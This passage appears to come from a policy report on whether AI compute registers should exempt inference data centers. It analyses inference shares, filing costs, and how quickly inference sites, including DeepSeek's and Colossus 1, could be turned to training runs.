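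A company-wide test also requires deciding which company some compute belongs to. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer other developers' models through their own cloud services, on their own machines. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic pays for the compute behind these services and records all the revenue as its own, whereas OpenAI before 2026 recorded 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. Epoch AI followed each company's accounting and thinks this choice could change its estimates of the developers' compute by 10% to 25%. It adds that a developer may not control these machines and so could not move them to research. A site test avoids this problem because the chips in a given building process customers' requests whichever company records the revenue.

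### Why the published shares disagree

Published figures for the share of compute used for inference range from about a twentieth at one small developer to two-thirds for AI computing as a whole. Most of them use different units or count different things.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the cost of serving paying customers at $2.38 billion and $1.02 billion for the same periods. Serving customers therefore took at most 27% of compute spending, down from 44%.

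These percentages measure inference by purpose and count only the paid service. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million in the first half of 2026. Including all of it would raise the share to 34%. The remaining $5.93 billion or more went to training, research and internal use, which include all the hard cases. Anthropic does not disclose how much of this compute ran models with fixed weights, so its total compute could be mostly inference by operation but about a quarter inference by purpose, much like the example site.

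The fall from 44% to 27% also does not mean that customers used Claude less, since spending on serving them more than doubled while spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold. Anthropic said that demand exceeded its available compute throughout, so the share partly reflects how the company chose to ration its chips. Voronoi's graphic *The Costs of AI Companies* appears to agree with the filing for 2025 as a whole. It gives Anthropic $2.7 billion of inference compute and $4.1 billion of R&D compute, so inference is 40% of the total. It also puts inference at about a fifth for MiniMax and a twentieth for Z.ai, both Chinese developers, although rounding makes these two figures imprecise.

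Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that R&D and inference each took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and that R&D took a larger share in 2024. The estimate probably leaves out the machines on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Epoch AI thinks these could equal up to 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. If they equaled 25% and Microsoft used them only for inference, the inference share would rise from 50% to 60% (75 out of 125).

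The half that goes to R&D is not all training either. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, about a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI did not release. Final runs took about 12% of R&D spending at Z.ai and about 23% at MiniMax. Many experiments change model weights and therefore count as training, but generating synthetic data does not. Nobody outside these companies knows how the remaining R&D spending divides between training and other work, so a reader can't convert an R&D share into a training share.

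Estimates for the whole industry also disagree. Deloitte, a consulting firm, puts inference at two-thirds of AI computing in 2026. ABI Research, a market research firm, expects inference to pass training in cloud capacity only by 2033. Part of the difference may come from scope, since AI computing includes machines outside the cloud. Capacity also differs from use, and neither firm's headline figure is enough to decide how to treat rollouts or internal use.

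The frontier developers' accounts are not enough to determine which firm is right, because most AI compute is probably elsewhere. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five largest developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It estimates that about 16 million were in operation worldwide, so the five account for 38%. The world total is uncertain, and if new chips take six months rather than three to enter service, it falls to 12 million and the five developers' share rises to about half.

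If the five developers have 38% of the world's AI compute and use half of it for inference, their inference accounts for 19% of the world total. Inference by all users would then account for between 19% of the world's AI compute, if everyone else only trained models, and 81%, if everyone else only ran them. Deloitte's two-thirds would require about 77% of the other compute to be used for inference. That is possible, as Epoch AI's list of likely uses for this compute includes recommendation systems and running openly published models. However, the list also includes smaller developers, who train their own models, and Epoch AI does not attempt a full breakdown.

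None of these figures gives the inference share at any single data center. If a company spends 27% of its compute budget on serving customers, each of its sites might divide its time in that proportion, or about a quarter of its capacity might serve customers full time while the rest never does. Even if inference takes two-thirds of AI computing, two-thirds of large sites would not necessarily qualify for an exemption, because inference may be concentrated in a few very large sites or spread across many that fall below the threshold. Only figures for each site would show how many qualify, and a register with no exemption would be one way to collect them.

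### Why FLOP/s is a poor measure of inference capacity

A rule with a higher threshold for inference sites would still measure those sites in FLOP/s. FLOP/s is a reasonable guide to how much training a site could do, though memory and networking matter for training too. It is a worse guide to how many people or programs a site can serve.

The reason is the way a model writes. It produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and for each token the chips read the model's weights from memory and do roughly two operations per weight. Take a model with 70 billion weights in 16-bit numbers, which occupies 140 gigabytes. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at 3.35 terabytes per second, so two H100s have to share the model. For one conversation, the time per token is roughly:

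reading the weights: 140 gigabytes ÷ 6.7 terabytes per second ≈ 21 milliseconds

doing the arithmetic: 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP ÷ (2 × 10^15 FLOP/s) ≈ 0.07 milliseconds

The chips could do the arithmetic about 300 times faster than they can read the weights. Operators reduce the gap by serving many conversations each time the chips read the weights. But the chips also have to keep a record of every open conversation in memory, and the record grows with the length of the text. SemiAnalysis found that long conversations strain the chip's memory and force operators to move some records to other kinds of storage. Agents make the problem worse because they read so much before they write. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* models an ordinary request as 8,000 tokens of input for 1,000 of output, and the larger of its two agentic cases as 128,000 tokens of input for the same output.

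Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory, which it can read at 4.8 terabytes per second. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the investment firm Wing, puts the H200's output at up to 1.9 times the H100's on a 70-billion-weight model. Each chip counts as one H100-equivalent. A site with 101,000 H200s would therefore have the same entry on a capacity register as a site with 101,000 H100s, although it might serve nearly twice as many users.

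Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises an index, published in November 2026, that compares chips for inference by their memory and the links between them as well as their FLOP/s. Epoch AI combined the index with chip sales to estimate that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. Each FLOP/s therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agentic inference as a year earlier. The estimate is based on sales and chip performance, not measurements at working sites, and the ratio for ordinary chat may be different.

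A fixed threshold of 10^21 FLOP/s for inference sites would allow more service each year. If the number of agents that a given amount of compute can run grows about 1.8 times a year, an unregistered site just below the line could run more than three times as many agents after two years. This growth is no reason to lower the threshold if inference sites matter only because they might be turned to training, since FLOP/s still approximates what a site could train. If officials also care about what the models do while they run, the rule needs either a second measure, such as an inference index or the number of tokens a site can produce per day, or a date by which the authority must review the threshold.

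## What it costs to register inference sites

Exempting inference sites, or setting a higher threshold for them, makes a rule harder to write and enforce, so it needs a reason. The usual reason is cost. The complaint is that the rule would otherwise be over-inclusive, covering sites it doesn't need to cover to serve its purpose.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) made a similar complaint about American export controls on AI chips, which it said applied "regardless of use case or cluster size". Those controls required licences, whereas an operator registered unnecessarily loses only staff time and some privacy. The strength of the argument for an exemption depends on how large those losses are.

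### Commerce's estimate and the replies to it

The only official estimate for a register of this kind is the 5,000 hours a year in the 2024 proposal. The Federal Register text gives this as a single total for models and clusters, with no breakdown between them or by company. The familiar figure of 333 hours per company comes from trade associations, which divided 5,000 by 15, the top of Commerce's range for the number of companies. Because they used the largest number of companies, 333 hours is the lowest average in that range, although U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) calls it a maximum. If only ten companies had to report, the average would be 500 hours.

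In comments filed in October 2024, the associations said the real figure would be higher. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* says that Commerce "vastly underestimates" the time involved. CCIA asked for filings once or twice a year instead of quarterly, and for 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions. It also wanted companies to be able to confirm that a previously reported cluster was still in operation instead of reporting its details again. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, also preferred one or two filings a year and worried about the burden on start-ups. The Chamber, after surveying its members, wanted one a year. None of the associations gave its own estimate of the hours. Their members know best how long such filings take, but they also have an interest in a high estimate.

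According to the Chamber's comment, a company would spend the hours coordinating the people who run its computing infrastructure, build its models, test them for dangerous behavior and forecast customers' demand for compute, along with their lawyers. Much of that work concerns models. Under the executive order behind the proposal, a cluster owner that developed no powerful models had to report only the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Commerce could have asked for more, since the list of topics it could ask about was open-ended, but an owner that only ran other companies' finished models would have had no training plans or test results to describe.

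Commerce's rule would also have partly provided for the "still in operation" notice, since a company with nothing new to report would only have had to confirm that. But the wording was unclear, and the Chamber asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. One more sentence in the rule could have settled this. For an inference site that opens and then runs unchanged, that sentence would remove most of the cost after the first filing.

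Less frequent reports might miss rapid breakthroughs. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, argued in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that even quarterly reports might miss them, and asked Commerce to request extra reports between the regular dates. The owner of an inference site could still report less often, confirming the entry once a year and filing in between only if the site's use changed.

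The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects to compute thresholds as such in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024). It argues that a model trained with less compute may perform better and be more dangerous than one trained with more, so reporting should depend on performance. It accepts that data on the AI industry would help the government, and its concern about the burden of reporting is for open-source projects, which often have no clear owner. Its objection to thresholds gives little support to an exemption for inference sites. A building has no performance to test until somebody loads a model onto its chips, and a register based on performance might well include an inference site that runs a very capable model but leave out a site that trains a weak one.

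### The sum for 100 extra sites

Suppose that a register without an exemption catches 100 inference sites that an exemption would have spared, that each takes the trade associations' 333 hours a year, and that an hour of staff or lawyers' time costs $150:

100 sites × 333 hours × $150 ≈ $5 million a year, or about $50,000 a site

The number of sites, the hourly rate, and the time each inference site takes, which is set equal to Commerce's estimate for the average company, are all assumptions, and all three are probably high. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of May 2026 show only about twenty sites above the running figure of 10^20 FLOP/s, including those used for training. The Energy Information Administration values respondents' time at $94.99 an hour in a notice about a proposed energy survey (EIA, 2026), and using that rate would lower the total to about $3.2 million. An owner that develops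 no models also has fewer questions to answer.

If Commerce's figure is far too low, as the associations claim, the hours could be ten times as many. Each site would then need 3,330 hours of work a year, more than one and a half full-time employees could do, at a cost of about $500,000. The 100 sites together would spend about $50 million.

For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a large AI site typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. A site with 101,000 H100s needs roughly 146 megawatts for its computing equipment, so it would cost about $6.4 billion. A site with the same capacity built with Nvidia's newer GB200, which needs less power, might cost nearer $4 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article, gives other estimates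 per gigawatt, from $35 billion by the brokerage Bernstein to Nvidia's own $50–60 billion. On any of these figures, a filing cost of $50,000 a year is less than 0.002% of the cost of the site, and even $500,000 is less than 0.02%. If the hardware in the $6.4 billion site lasts five years (another assumption), it loses about $100,000 of value an hour, so the lower filing cost equals about half an hour of depreciation and the higher one about five hours.

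Filing costs are so small beside the billions a data center costs that they are very unlikely to stop anyone from building an inference site or to make them build it abroad. The comparison doesn't show that a filing is worth having, because almost any paperwork is cheap beside such a building. How much a filing matters also depends on the threshold. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would register clusters of 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000. A filing that cost $50,000 a year would equal a tenth of that price annually, and SIIA's concern for start-ups would be justified. At a threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s, a start-up is more likely to be a tenant than an owner, and it would feel the burden only if the owner had to ask what it uses the chips for.

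### Lawyers, secrets and delay

Besides staff hours, an operator may also pay for legal review. Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm, notes that failure to report could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company of this size, but the possibility of prison gives whoever signs the filing a good reason to have lawyers check it. After the first response, Commerce planned to give operators only 14 days to complete an incomplete filing and seven to answer a request for clarification. These deadlines would have kept staff busy but would not have delayed construction, because operators did not need Commerce's approval.

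Trade secrets are a more serious concern. A competitor could learn a good deal from what an operator plans to buy in the next six months, which reflects its forecast of customer demand, but little from the address and size of a finished site. Commerce proposed to treat the filings as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids publishing them unless the President determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber still wanted assurance that nobody could obtain the filings through a Freedom of Information Act request. A drafter could give every registrant that assurance or leave purchase plans off the form for inference sites.

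### What the authority has to read

SIIA warned that an "overwhelming volume of data" could make the information less valuable to Commerce, and CCIA made a similar point about the work of reviewing it. Fifteen companies filing quarterly would send 60 filings a year, and a hundred additional sites filing separately would add 400. Assuming an official needs a day to read each filing, the additional ones would occupy about two people full time. That is a modest expense for a government but could be a large one for a small office.

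Almost all of this work comes from the length and frequency of the filings. If the operators of the 100 sites each sent one page a year with the declared use at the top, an official could set the filings aside in a few days and return to one only when something changed.

How informative these entries are also depends on what the authority wants to know. *Information is Power* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, recommends that Congress require data centers to report their electricity consumption separately for training and inference. It notes that estimates of the energy a single language model query uses range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, depending on the method, because researchers lack primary data. Only the operators of inference sites could supply that data. A register of frontier training doesn't need these figures, but a government that wants both kinds of information could collect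 them in one filing.

### A central list as a target

A list of the country's largest AI sites would be useful to a spy or a saboteur. SIIA mentioned recent breaches of government-held information and criticized Commerce's plan to collect filings by email. If a company emails an encrypted file and then the password in a second email, anyone who gets into the inbox can open the file. SIIA suggested a secure online portal and isolated storage, which would protect the entries for both training and inference sites.

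An attacker would gain little from the basic entries for the largest sites, because the public can already look up roughly where they are and how large they are. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how researchers can find and measure these sites from outside. Registration is riskier for smaller or deliberately obscure sites, and for any site whose entry describes which models' weights it holds and how it guards them. Those details need much stronger protection than an address, or separate storage.

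Exempting inference sites would shorten the register but make it more revealing if stolen, because most of the sites left on it would be training sites. An intruder who stole the names and addresses from a register of every large site would not learn which ones train frontier models.

### The cost of being listed and the cost of what follows

Some of the objections to registers concern duties that a law may attach to a listing, such as audits, security standards or checks on customers. Britain's cyber security bill shows the difference in scale, because the government estimated the two kinds of cost separately. The impact assessment, Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), expects 64 data center operators to come under the new rules and gives these central estimates for each of them, in 2025 prices:

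| Cost to one operator | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and understanding the rules | £1,133 | Once |
| Showing the regulator evidence of compliance | £519 | Every year |
| Additional physical security | £114,454 | Once |
| Additional cyber security | £181,464 to £211,363 | Every year |

Over ten years, without discounting, the paperwork in the first two rows costs about £6,300 and the security duties in the last two cost between £1.9 million and £2.2 million, more than 300 times as much. The department also estimated smaller costs for changing contracts and reporting incidents. The figures are rough, because the security costs come from a survey of businesses that the existing rules already cover, in sectors such as energy and transport, and the hours of paperwork come partly from conversations with the department's own lawyers. But even if the paperwork cost ten times the estimate,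 the security duties would still cost over 30 times as much.

An exemption would therefore save an inference site a great deal only if it covered expensive duties and not just the listing. A drafter can list inference sites without imposing those duties on them by specifying which sites each duty covers. Operators may still suspect that once a legislature has a list, it will soon add duties for the sites on it. That fear is reasonable, since a list makes later rules easier to enforce, but an exemption offers weak protection because the legislature can repeal it.

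### Fewer filings or fewer questions

Statistical agencies face the same complaint about burden, and they often respond by asking less. In its notice, EIA proposes replacing a form of more than 250 questions with one of about 60 and letting respondents choose the questions that apply to them. It expects 4,500 respondents to spend a total of 8,484 hours a year on the new form, or just under two hours each. In its pilot surveys of data centers, EIA sends each site only some of the questions to limit the work, according to its letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren (EIA 2026). The agency also proposed to survey fewer businesses with the shorter form, but a register cannot do this because it is meant to show every site above the threshold.

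At $150 an hour, a two-hour form would cost $300 a year for each inference site, or $30,000 for 100 sites. If the trade associations' complaint applied here too, and the form really took ten times as long, the cost would be $3,000 per site. An operator exempted from a short form would therefore save at most $3,000 per site a year.

Claiming an exemption also takes paperwork, however. The owner of a site knows its location and chip count, but must also produce chip-hour records and, at a shared site, figures from each tenant. If that took more than a couple of hours a year, an exempt owner would do more work than a registered one.

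The burden argument therefore supports shorter, less frequent filings for inference sites rather than an exemption. It would support an exemption if the threshold were low enough to cover small operators, or if a law attached the same expensive duties to every entry and the drafter had no power to separate them.

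## How quickly an inference site can be turned to training

Registering an inference site is a small burden, so the case for exempting it depends mainly on how quickly its operator could switch it to training. A site with ordinary AI chips on one fast network could probably switch in hours or days. An operator that first had to build the network would need months, and some chips built only for inference may never be worth training on.

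### What a training run needs besides chips

Of the things a large training run needs, an inference site is most likely to lack a fast network between its chips. In such a run, the chips have to exchange results before the next step can start, and they do little useful work during the exchange. Slow links therefore lengthen every step, and a run may have hundreds of thousands of steps.

Inference also needs fast links, but between far fewer machines than training does. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes one of DeepSeek's large models split across 12 servers with eight H100s each, and those 96 chips had to exchange data constantly. A chat site could consist of many such groups with only slow links between them. It would then have the lower layers of a training network but not the fast switches and cables that join the groups.

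No operator appears to have published how long it took to add that upper layer to a working inference site. Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's first large site in Memphis, gives a rough upper limit. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), construction began on April 24, 2024, in a former Electrolux building, and the site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents by September 2. SpaceXAI therefore built an entire training site, including the network, in a little over four months. Few companies build that fast, and a switch shortage could delay anyone, but refitting the network alone is a smaller job.

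Training also takes more memory than inference, for which two H100s can hold a 70-billion-weight model. A common training method stores four numbers for each weight: the weight itself, the proposed change to it, and two running averages of past changes. At four bytes per number, the total is:

70 × 10^9 weights × 16 bytes = 1,120 gigabytes

That would fill 14 H100s, not counting the memory for the intermediate results of each step. A site with tens of thousands of H100s has plenty of memory for this, and the software only has to spread the model over more chips.

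Training needs storage for its data and for checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model that let a run resume after a fault. DeepSeek's *open infra index* describes one file system that serves training data, checkpoints and the stored conversation records that speed up inference. On 180 servers it can read about 7 terabytes per second. If a checkpoint of a trillion-weight model is 12 terabytes, that system could load it in about two seconds. A site whose storage read only 10 gigabytes per second would need 20 minutes, which hardly matters in a run that lasts weeks.

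Electricity and cooling are less straightforward. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the power needs of training and inference as comparable overall. But training keeps thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days or months, whereas the power used for inference rises and falls with users' daily habits. If a site's builders sized the cooling for every chip at full load, it can support training. If they assumed that demand would fall at night, the operator would have to limit the chips' power or add cooling. Changes of this kind took SpaceXAI some weeks. Epoch AI's estimate of the running capacity at Colossus 1 fell from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, when satellite images showed that some chillers had been removed and large cooling towers added. The estimate recovered about seven weeks later, when Epoch AI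 expected a third substation to be supplying power.

Training can also cause sudden swings in power. Thousands of chips pause together to exchange results or save a checkpoint, and Mughees and colleagues write that a facility's power can drop within seconds from nearly full to an idle level of 20–25%, then recover just as fast. A site with 150,000 H100s needs about 218 megawatts for its computing equipment, so a pause by every chip could cut the load by more than 160 megawatts. Inference also has bursts, but requests arrive independently, so they are less likely to change the whole site's load at once. Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility, traced a sustained oscillation of about 14.7 cycles per second in a regional line to a single data center campus.

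Operators can smooth training's power swings with batteries in the racks or on the site, or by throttling servers. Large batteries may take months to buy and install. Throttling needs no new equipment, so an operator in a hurry could probably start with that and accept slower training. The grid company might be the first to notice the switch to training.

### Operators who lend inference chips to training

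Some operators already move machines routinely between inference and training. DeepSeek has described how it does this in the most detail. Its chat services run on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and use the same number formats as its training runs. According to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an English version of the company's account, DeepSeek uses all the servers for inference during the busy daytime and moves some to research and training at night.

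In the 24 hours from noon on February 27, 2025, DeepSeek's inference used 278 eight-chip servers at its peak and 226.75 on average. On average, then, about 51 servers, or 410 chips, were spare, a modest 18% of the peak fleet. But that fleet's 2,224 chips were slightly more than the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained the same models, according to *How DeepSeek Did It*. If DeepSeek had stopped serving customers, it would have had about as many chips for a new model as it had used for the last one. The account does not specify what the servers were used for at night, and "research and training" could mean many small experiments.

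ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a larger fleet and kept inference and training on separate machines. *Lyra* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that 42% of its roughly 4,000 inference GPUs were in use in the quietest hours and 95% at the peak. Meanwhile, jobs on a training cluster of about 3,500 GPUs waited more than 3,000 seconds on average to start.

Lyra is software that lends idle inference servers to training. The inference side decides how many whole servers it can spare, and the training side fills them with jobs. When users return, Lyra first shrinks the jobs that can run on fewer chips, then stops others if it needs more servers back. Li and colleagues tested it in a simulator on a 15-day record of more than 50,000 jobs. It cut the average wait by a factor of 1.53 and raised use of the chips by up to 25%. Part of the gain came from letting jobs grow and shrink. *Aryl* (Li,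 Xu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, reports that lending alone raised combined use of the inference and training clusters from 52% to 66%.

Li and colleagues also built a test system with 64 GPUs and measured how long it took to save a training job's state, shut the job down, restart it on other servers and load the state. This took 63 seconds on average. Those jobs used at most 16 GPUs, so moving a job that runs across 100,000 chips would take longer, and an operator that had never run one that large might need days or weeks to find faulty cables and tune the software. But the switch itself does not require an engineer to touch the machines.

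There is less evidence from the largest developers. Anthropic's prospectus calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads", Tom's Hardware reports, but doesn't explain how the company divides it. Axios' unnamed source described training scheduled around peak hours, which is consistent with a shared pool. The prospectus is stronger evidence because a company can face legal claims if its prospectus is misleading. But a shared pool could consist of some buildings that always train and others that always serve customers, so neither source shows that any particular site switches between the two.

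### Colossus 1 changes hands

Colossus 1 apparently changed its use, though from training to inference rather than the reverse. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, built it to develop its Grok models. By February 2025 the site had about 200,000 GPUs, and the company reported running jobs on more than 150,000 of them, according to Epoch AI. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all of the site's capacity. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* puts this at more than 220,000 GPUs, available "within the month".

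If Anthropic began using the site on June 1, as Epoch AI assumes, the change of user took less than four weeks. Satellite images from mid-June show no major changes since February, but they cannot show whether anyone replaced the network inside.

News reports gave technical reasons for SpaceXAI's decision to rent out the site. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company had trouble with delays in the links between Colossus 1 and two campuses more than 10 miles away, and that an aging network and a mixture of chips made this worse. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* cites an analysis by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, which counted about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 newer GB200s. In synchronized training, the faster chips finish each step early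 and sit idle, and SpaceXAI reportedly used only 11% of the site's computing power. Anthropic can serve customers on the same mixture because each copy of Claude runs separately.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than the two headlines, which suggest that SpaceXAI could not train Grok at Colossus 1. If all the chips trained together, only the newest would have to slow down, because the H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic speed. Epoch AI counts 30,000 of the newest chips and 276,000 H100-equivalents in all. If all 230,000 chips ran at H100 speed, the site would keep 230/276, or 83%, of its capacity. Mixed chips would then explain a loss of about a sixth, and the network, the software or a lack of work must explain most of the rest. SpaceXAI could also have avoided the loss from mixed chips by training on the H100s and H200s and giving the newer chips other work.

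Even at 11% of its peak, Colossus 1 could complete 10^26 operations in about 38 days. It may therefore still be able to train a frontier model, even though it was a poor choice for its owner, which had a newer and more uniform site nearby. The trouble with the distant campuses is better evidence that joining several sites for one run remains difficult. Developers may get better at this, and barriers at a single site would then matter less.

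It is less clear how Anthropic uses Colossus 1. It said in May that the capacity would directly improve service for Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers, which implies inference, but it has not published how much of the chips' time goes to inference. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) describes the site as built for training, fine-tuning and inference. Anthropic could also have moved customers' requests to Memphis and trained models on the machines elsewhere that had been answering them. Its training capacity would then have grown without any site in Memphis switching to training.

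The arrangement could also end quickly. According to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*, the contracts first covered about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, along with their storage and networks. SpaceX acknowledges in its prospectus that it has to balance this customer's needs against its own, such as training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that the periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027, after which either can leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI could then have Colossus 1 back about three months after deciding it wanted the chips. Anthropic could change what it runs there without notice, unless the contract limits its use.

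### Chips built for inference

Some chips are mainly for running finished models. A site full of them might be unable to train models, might be able to do so only at a cost nobody would pay, or might train them quite well even though the chipmaker does not advertise it.

A chip's name is weak evidence of what it can be used for. Despite its name, Amazon's Trainium is used by Anthropic to run Claude as well as train it, as are Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. ByteDance's inference servers used Nvidia's T4, a small GPU for inference, while its training servers mainly used the larger V100. Li and colleagues could still train on the T4s. Because the T4 has less memory, they had each chip process less data at a time and used more chips to compensate. In their test system, three loaned inference servers had the computing capability of one training server. At most 21% of ByteDance's training jobs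 could run on any type of GPU, and the rest were submitted for a specific one. Training on T4s was worthwhile when they would otherwise have sat idle, but few companies would have bought them for a large training run.

Newer designs differ more from one another:

| Chip | Likely position on training | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras' wafer-scale processor | Practical | Cerebras sells the same processor for training and inference, but a site equipped for inference may lack the separate memory units that hold the weights during training |
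| Google's inference TPU | Possible, probably uneconomic for large runs | Large models need plenty of memory and fast links for inference too, but Google offers a separate TPU for training |
| Nvidia's Groq-based chip | Uneconomic, perhaps impossible in practice | Its very small memory makes training take thousands of chips even for a medium-sized model |

These positions are based on the designs, not on tests. The reasoning is clearest for the Groq-based chip, which keeps weights in a few hundred megabytes of very fast on-chip memory. If each chip had 500 megabytes, an operator would need 280 of them to hold the 70-billion-weight model for inference. Training it by the method described above would take at least 2,240 chips, even if Nvidia supplied the software. Nvidia also pairs these chips with ordinary GPUs, so a site with Groq-based chips probably also has many chips that can train.

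A register's rules could let operators exclude from the count any chip that cannot practically train models, if the manufacturer confirms this in writing and explains why. This exclusion would not cover most current inference sites, because H100s and their successors can do both training and inference. Chips that never update a model's weights can also still contribute to training by generating rollouts for reinforcement learning.

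### The sum for 150,000 H100s

Suppose an operator turns an inference site with 150,000 H100-equivalents over to one training run, and the chips reach 30% of their peak speed:

150,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 4.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s

10^26 FLOP ÷ (4.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s) ≈ 2.2 million seconds, or about 26 days

If the operator trains only for eight hours each night, it completes about 1.3 × 10^24 operations a night and needs 77 nights to reach 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP, the amount above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, takes about 2.6 days of continuous use or eight nights. The 30% is towards the upper end of the range that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training. At 15%, all of these times would double.

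The calculation assumes that the network can carry one job across all 150,000 chips. If it can't, the operator can run several smaller jobs at once but can't simply add up their operations to get one larger model. The table compares a run on the full site with two smaller ones. One uses the share of capacity that DeepSeek's inference left free on average, and the other uses 16,000 chips, the number that Mughees and colleagues give for Meta's Llama 3 405B.

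| Chips in the run, at 30% of peak | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| All 150,000, day and night | 2.6 days | 26 days |
| All 150,000, eight hours a night | 8 nights | 77 nights |
| 18% of the site on average over the day | 14 days | 140 days |
| 16,000, because the network can't link more | 24 days | 241 days |

A run that uses spare capacity also needs software that can add and remove chips as user demand changes. Li and colleagues limited this to models whose training scales well, and to a set range of chip counts, so a run that grew and shrank by tens of thousands of chips every day would be harder than the table implies. Switching also takes time. If starting and stopping took a total of one hour each night, the run would take 88 nights instead of 77.

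A slow network therefore adds months to a run of 10^26 operations but much less to one of 10^25. At 16,000 chips, the smaller run would still finish within three months, so a drafter concerned about models of that size can't rely on a slow network as a barrier. It is a better barrier against the largest runs, unless the operator has upgraded it.

Lost revenue may discourage an operator from switching to training more than the equipment does. The 26-day run would use about 93 million chip-hours, worth roughly $140 million to $280 million at Denain and Wu's assumed prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware. At that ratio, the same chip-hours could have earned between $0.9 billion and $1.9 billion. The ratio is an average, and extra capacity would bring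 in less once a company had met demand, but Anthropic said its customers wanted more compute than it had.

A developer with paying customers would therefore rather train at night, or on chips it bought for training, than close a busy service for a month. The calculation changes if demand falls, if a competitor releases a better model, or if the developer expects a new model to earn more than the revenue lost that month. An authority would also want to know about a training run at those times, but a site exempted because its owner was making money from inference would still be exempt if it switched to training when inference stopped being profitable.

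### Why reinforcement learning needs less conversion

Everything so far concerns pre-training, in which all the chips work on weight updates. Reinforcement learning needs much less conversion because it consists largely of rollouts, which are a form of inference. A site can produce rollouts with software much like the software it uses to answer customers, and each rollout is independent, so the groups of chips don't have to exchange results. The site only has to add grading and weight updates, and only the updates need a training network.

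If rollouts take 80% of the chip-hours in a reinforcement learning run at the same site, the operator can produce them on 120,000 chips in the groups that already serve customers and use the other 30,000 for updates. It then needs a fast network across 30,000 chips instead of 150,000. If it runs the updates at a second site, the inference site needs no training network.

Little data would travel between two such sites. In LMSYS' test, each server that wrote answers produced about 22,300 tokens per second. If all 18,750 servers at a site of 150,000 H100s matched that rate, the site would produce about 420 million tokens per second. At four bytes a token, that is about 1.7 gigabytes, or 13 gigabits, per second. In the other direction, the inference site would periodically need a fresh copy of the weights. A trillion weights stored as 8-bit numbers take up one terabyte, which a 100-gigabit link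 could deliver in 80 seconds. A single 100-gigabit link, the lower of the two speeds in American cluster definitions, could therefore carry all the traffic for the run.

Rollouts also fit well into idle hours. *ModelLess* (2026), a paper on sharing GPUs between different kinds of inference, describes a system that lends chips to rollouts and other work that can wait, one copy of a model at a time, and can take them back within seconds. The paper contrasts training jobs, which typically save their progress between steps and can tolerate minutes of interruption, with live services, which have to be running again within seconds. An operator can give up a few unfinished rollouts when customers return, whereas stopping one large training job affects every chip it uses.

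Reinforcement learning starts from a pre-trained model, so a developer must first pre-train one or choose one whose weights are public. An inference site could then supply most of the computation for reinforcement learning without changing its network, chips or power equipment. A rule requiring notice before the site is "used for training" would not cover this unless it counted rollouts as training.

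## What risks inference capacity carries without any training

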